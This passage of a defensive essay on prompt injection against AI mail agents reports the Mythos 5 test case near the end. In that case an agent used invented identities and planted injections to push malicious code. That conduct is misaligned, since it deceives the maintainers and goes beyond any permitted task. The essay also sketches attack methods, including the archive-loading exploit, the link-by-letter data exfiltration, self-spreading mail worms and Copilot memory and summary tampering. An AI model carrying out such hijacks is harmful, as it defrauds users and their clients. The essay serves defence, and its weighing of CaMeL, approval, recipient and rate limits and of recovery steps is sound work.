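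Willison describes an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen. None of 720 injection attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in the coding tool Claude Code. The tool was in auto mode, where an automated check approves or blocks the agent's actions. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.4%. If attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, the rate could be as high as about 4%, because there were only 72 scenarios.

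Fernando Irarrázaval publicly invited people to email an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to extract a secret from it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The agent had instructions not to obey emails. A similar rule failed to protect passwords when Varonis tested other models. But extracting a secret that an agent has been told to guard is probably harder than getting it to send a polite message about an invoice.

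In August the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked 80% of the time. Claude Code unpacked an archive and ran a program that loaded the attacker's file in place of a standard component. A reader pointed out to Willison that this wasn't really prompt injection, because the model never treated outside text as an instruction. Training against injections may not help against such an attack, which could still give the attacker control of the accountant's computer.

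### Keeping strangers' text away from decisions

A different approach is to assume that a model will sometimes obey planted text, and design the software so that the text can't determine the agent's actions. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) introduced such a system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

CaMeL uses two models. The first sees the user's request but no outside text, and writes a short program listing the steps to take. The second reads the outside text and extracts the information the program needs, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of information came from and who may receive it, and checks these records against a set of rules before every tool call.

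Suppose the accountant asks the agent to answer today's questions about tax deadlines. The first model writes a program that fetches the new mail, has the second model extract the questions, looks up the dates and sends each answer to the person who asked. The second model reads the injection in the supplier's email, but the program has already been written, so the injection cannot add a step that writes to all 200 clients.

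The injection can still corrupt the information that the second model extracts. If a client asks where to send a payment, that model might take the false bank details from the supplier's email. CaMeL's records help because a rule can use them to stop the software from putting anything from a supplier's email into a message to a client. Such a rule would also stop Morris II.

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test involving mail, banking and travel, compared with 84% for an undefended system. A loss of seven percentage points seems acceptable for the accountant. The loss could be larger in practice, because people like mail agents partly for their ability to deal with whatever arrives. If the accountant says only "handle my inbox", the next steps depend on what the emails contain, and the first model can't plan them without reading the mail.

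Somebody also has to write the rules. If they are too strict, the agent will keep asking for permission, and if they are too loose, the false bank details may get through. CaMeL also doesn't prevent the second model from giving the accountant a misleading summary, which the accountant might pass on to clients in good faith.

Google has tried a milder form of separation. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether an agent's plan fits what the user wants, and Google keeps outside content away from this model so that an injection can't reach it, Gizmodo reported. The critic would probably flag a plan to write to every client if the accountant had asked for a summary. It would be less useful against a single false account number in an otherwise expected reply, because it can't read the mail to see where the number came from.

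### Limits on sending

OpenAI compares an agent to a customer support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its system limits refunds no matter what the worker believes. For a mail agent, equivalent limits could require approval, restrict recipients and cap the number of messages.

Requiring human approval puts a person between the hijacked agent and its contacts, but people get used to clicking "yes". Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid developers, let them work with a coding agent and replaced one of its permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Willison reports that only 13.6% refused it. Anthropic calculated that auto mode, its automated check, would have blocked 89% of these commands. The company has an interest in that comparison, though Willison also thinks an automated check is safer than asking people to approve every few steps.

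Suppose the accountant is no more attentive than those developers. If the agent asks once for permission to write to all 200 clients, there is an 86% chance that every email goes out. If it asks separately for each email, and the accountant stops the agent at the first refusal, about six emails go out on average (0.864 ÷ 0.136). The accountant might do better, because a wrong account number for their own practice is easier to spot than a bad computer command. But anyone would soon stop paying attention to 200 requests a day, so it makes sense to save approval for rare and serious actions. Cross suggests requiring it for bulk messages and for overwriting shared files.

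A list of permitted recipients can stop an agent from sending stolen records to a stranger, but the accountant's clients have to be on the list, so it doesn't stop an injection from spreading to them. A stricter rule would let the agent reply only to the person whose email it is answering. An injection from the supplier could then reach only the supplier, unless, like Morris II, it stayed in the mailbox until the agent retrieved it for a reply to a client. To prevent that, the software would also have to keep the supplier's emails out of the context window when the agent writes to clients.

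A rate cap limits how much damage a hijacked agent can do before somebody notices. If the agent can write to only 20 clients a day and the practice discovers the hijack after one day, the false bank details reach 20 clients instead of 200. If one client in ten acted on them, two would pay into the wrong account instead of 20.

The same cap might not stop a worm. Suppose a quarter of those 20 clients have agents that can send mail without approval, and the worm infects 40% of such agents, as AgentWorm did with the most resistant model in its main tests. Each victim would then infect two others in the day before discovery, so the outbreak would grow. Lowering the cap to fewer than ten clients a day would stop the growth, but it might also delay ordinary mail in tax season. No cap helps much against an attacker who only wants a large payment from a single large client.

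Some limits check the content of outgoing data. OpenAI's Safe Url feature detects when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, then blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent. This can prevent tax records from leaking through a web link. It isn't designed to catch false bank details, because those come from the attacker and aren't the accountant's confidential information.

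Exceptions can also weaken a limit. Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to visit only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, with an exception for links on pages the tool had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links, much as ZombieAgent had done with ChatGPT. Anthropic then removed the exception, which closed this route whatever the attacker wrote. Microsoft's first fix for the Word worm, by contrast, had worked only until Måløy changed his wording.

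### Checks by the recipient

The accountant's clients can't control how the practice sets up its agent, but they can decide what an email can authorise. If they always phone a number they already have before changing payment details, the attack fails at its last step. A client's agent needs the same restriction in its software. Without it, the agent may update the payment record before a person reads the message.

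Labels could help recipients decide how carefully to read a message. Many companies already mark mail from outside the organisation, and Microsoft now relies on that mark in its fix for a flaw in Copilot in Outlook. Måløy had found that hidden instructions in outside emails could make Copilot change meeting times in a daily summary, put internal material into replies to an attacker, or report a cyberattack that wasn't happening. The fix works only if the customer has turned on the external-sender flag. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-55145 Outlook Copilot Tampering Vulnerability* (2026) therefore says that customers must take action, and those who miss the notice may remain exposed.

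An external-sender label wouldn't help the accountant's clients much, because every email from the practice would have one. A label showing that an agent wrote the email would be more informative. The mail software would have to add it, since a hijacked model could leave it out. A client could then insist that a person at the practice confirm any agent-written message about money.

An intruder who signs in to the mailbox directly could still send mail without such a label, so its absence would prove nothing. People may also stop noticing the label once most business mail carries it. Agents don't reliably heed labels either, as Lee and Tiwari found when they marked messages by origin. A label for agents is therefore most useful when the recipient's software enforces it, for example by blocking payment changes whenever agent-written mail is in the context window.

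A large mail provider can also compare messages across many mailboxes. A worm that copies itself word for word leaves the same passage in mail from many unrelated senders, a pattern no single mail client could notice. The worm would be harder to detect this way if it reworded itself each time it spread.

### Recovery after a hijack

If the accountant discovers the hijack after some emails have gone out, they should first stop the agent and cancel its access tokens through the mail provider. Cancelling the tokens immediately prevents the agent from sending more emails. The accountant should also change the password if someone may have stolen it. Asking the agent to clean up after itself is unwise, because in some of Rehberger's tests, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command.

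The practice also has to clean everything the agent might read again. That includes its memory, instruction files, skills and scheduled tasks, any inbox rules it created, the supplier's original email, and copies in the sent folder, which the agent may retrieve later. If the accountant issues new tokens while an infected memory remains, the attack can resume using them. Restoring a backup from before the infection is safer than editing files by hand, provided somebody knows when the infection began.

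Two of Måløy's findings show that cleanup may have to extend beyond the original malicious content. In June he disclosed that a malicious web page could make Copilot save an unwanted memory, which persisted across the user's sessions until someone deleted it. Microsoft fixed that flaw for all customers. Deleting the Word worm's first document does not remove the documents infected since, which may already be on other people's computers.

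The practice should check the provider's logs as well as the sent folder to find out what was sent, because an intruder may have edited the folder. Documents are harder to trace than emails. Måløy suggests that each document made with an AI assistant should carry a record of its sources and the model's changes. This would let an investigator find every report that drew on the infected file, though it wouldn't prevent an infection. The practice would still have to correct those reports, and a halved figure may already be in a client's tax return.

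Contacts need a warning before the investigation is finished. Most of the successful logins in the Indiana experiment came within half a day, and a client could pay an invoice just as quickly. The accountant should telephone clients, starting with those who have the largest payments, because an email correcting the bank details may look like another fraud if it comes from the address that sent the false ones.

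The accountant's warning should describe the false message without including it, because clients' agents may read the injection in a forwarded copy and obey it. Clients who paid should call their banks. Clients whose agents read the message should check those agents' memories, files and sent mail. If an agent passed the injection on, the client should warn their own contacts too.

### Training or limits

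The case for relying on training has become much stronger. OpenAI expects each generation of attacking models to make the next generation of agents more robust. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack", and that auto mode carried far less risk from injection and data theft than review by an average person. If this progress continues, strict limits may one day harm users more than the attacks they prevent would.

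But neither company relies on training alone. OpenAI combines it with safeguards and monitoring. It has also accepted that prompt injection may never disappear completely, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. Auto mode is a check outside the model taking the actions. Microsoft wrote in June that "prompting alone is not a reliable security boundary", though this applies more to written instructions than to training.

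Willison would rather not give agents access to data or tools that an attacker could use to do harm. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) similarly recommends that an agent without human supervision do no more than two of three things in one session: read untrusted text, reach private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with outsiders. The accountant's agent does all three every morning. To comply, the practice would have to let it draft replies but not send them, or supervise it closely, and either would remove much of the reason for having it.

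Limits also protect against agents that misbehave without an attacker. In late July 2026, agents in a test by Britain's AI Security Institute targeted real people and organisations on the open internet. In the most serious case, according to Willison, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It emailed the project's maintainers under invented names and planted a prompt injection for other coding agents to find. The attempts failed. The institute had switched off some of the developers' safety filters. Nobody had hijacked the agent, so training it to ignore injections would not have helped. Blocking its access to outside email and websites would have stopped it from reaching those people.

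Training makes successful injections rarer, but one that succeeds may work on every agent that uses the same model. A limit in the surrounding software doesn't depend on the injection's wording, so it still holds when someone finds an injection that gets past the training. That matters more to the accountant's clients than a further drop in the average failure rate, because they can't tell whether the practice's agent has just received one of the rare injections that work.

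The limits can be narrow if they cover the most harmful actions. The practice could let its agent answer questions about deadlines and missing receipts, but have the mail software hold any message that contains an account number until a person has checked the number against the practice's records. A simple program can recognise an account number no matter how persuasive the rest of the email is. An attacker might instead send a link to a page with the false details, so the software would also have to hold messages with unfamiliar links. Some harmless replies would then be delayed until the accountant had time to look at them.
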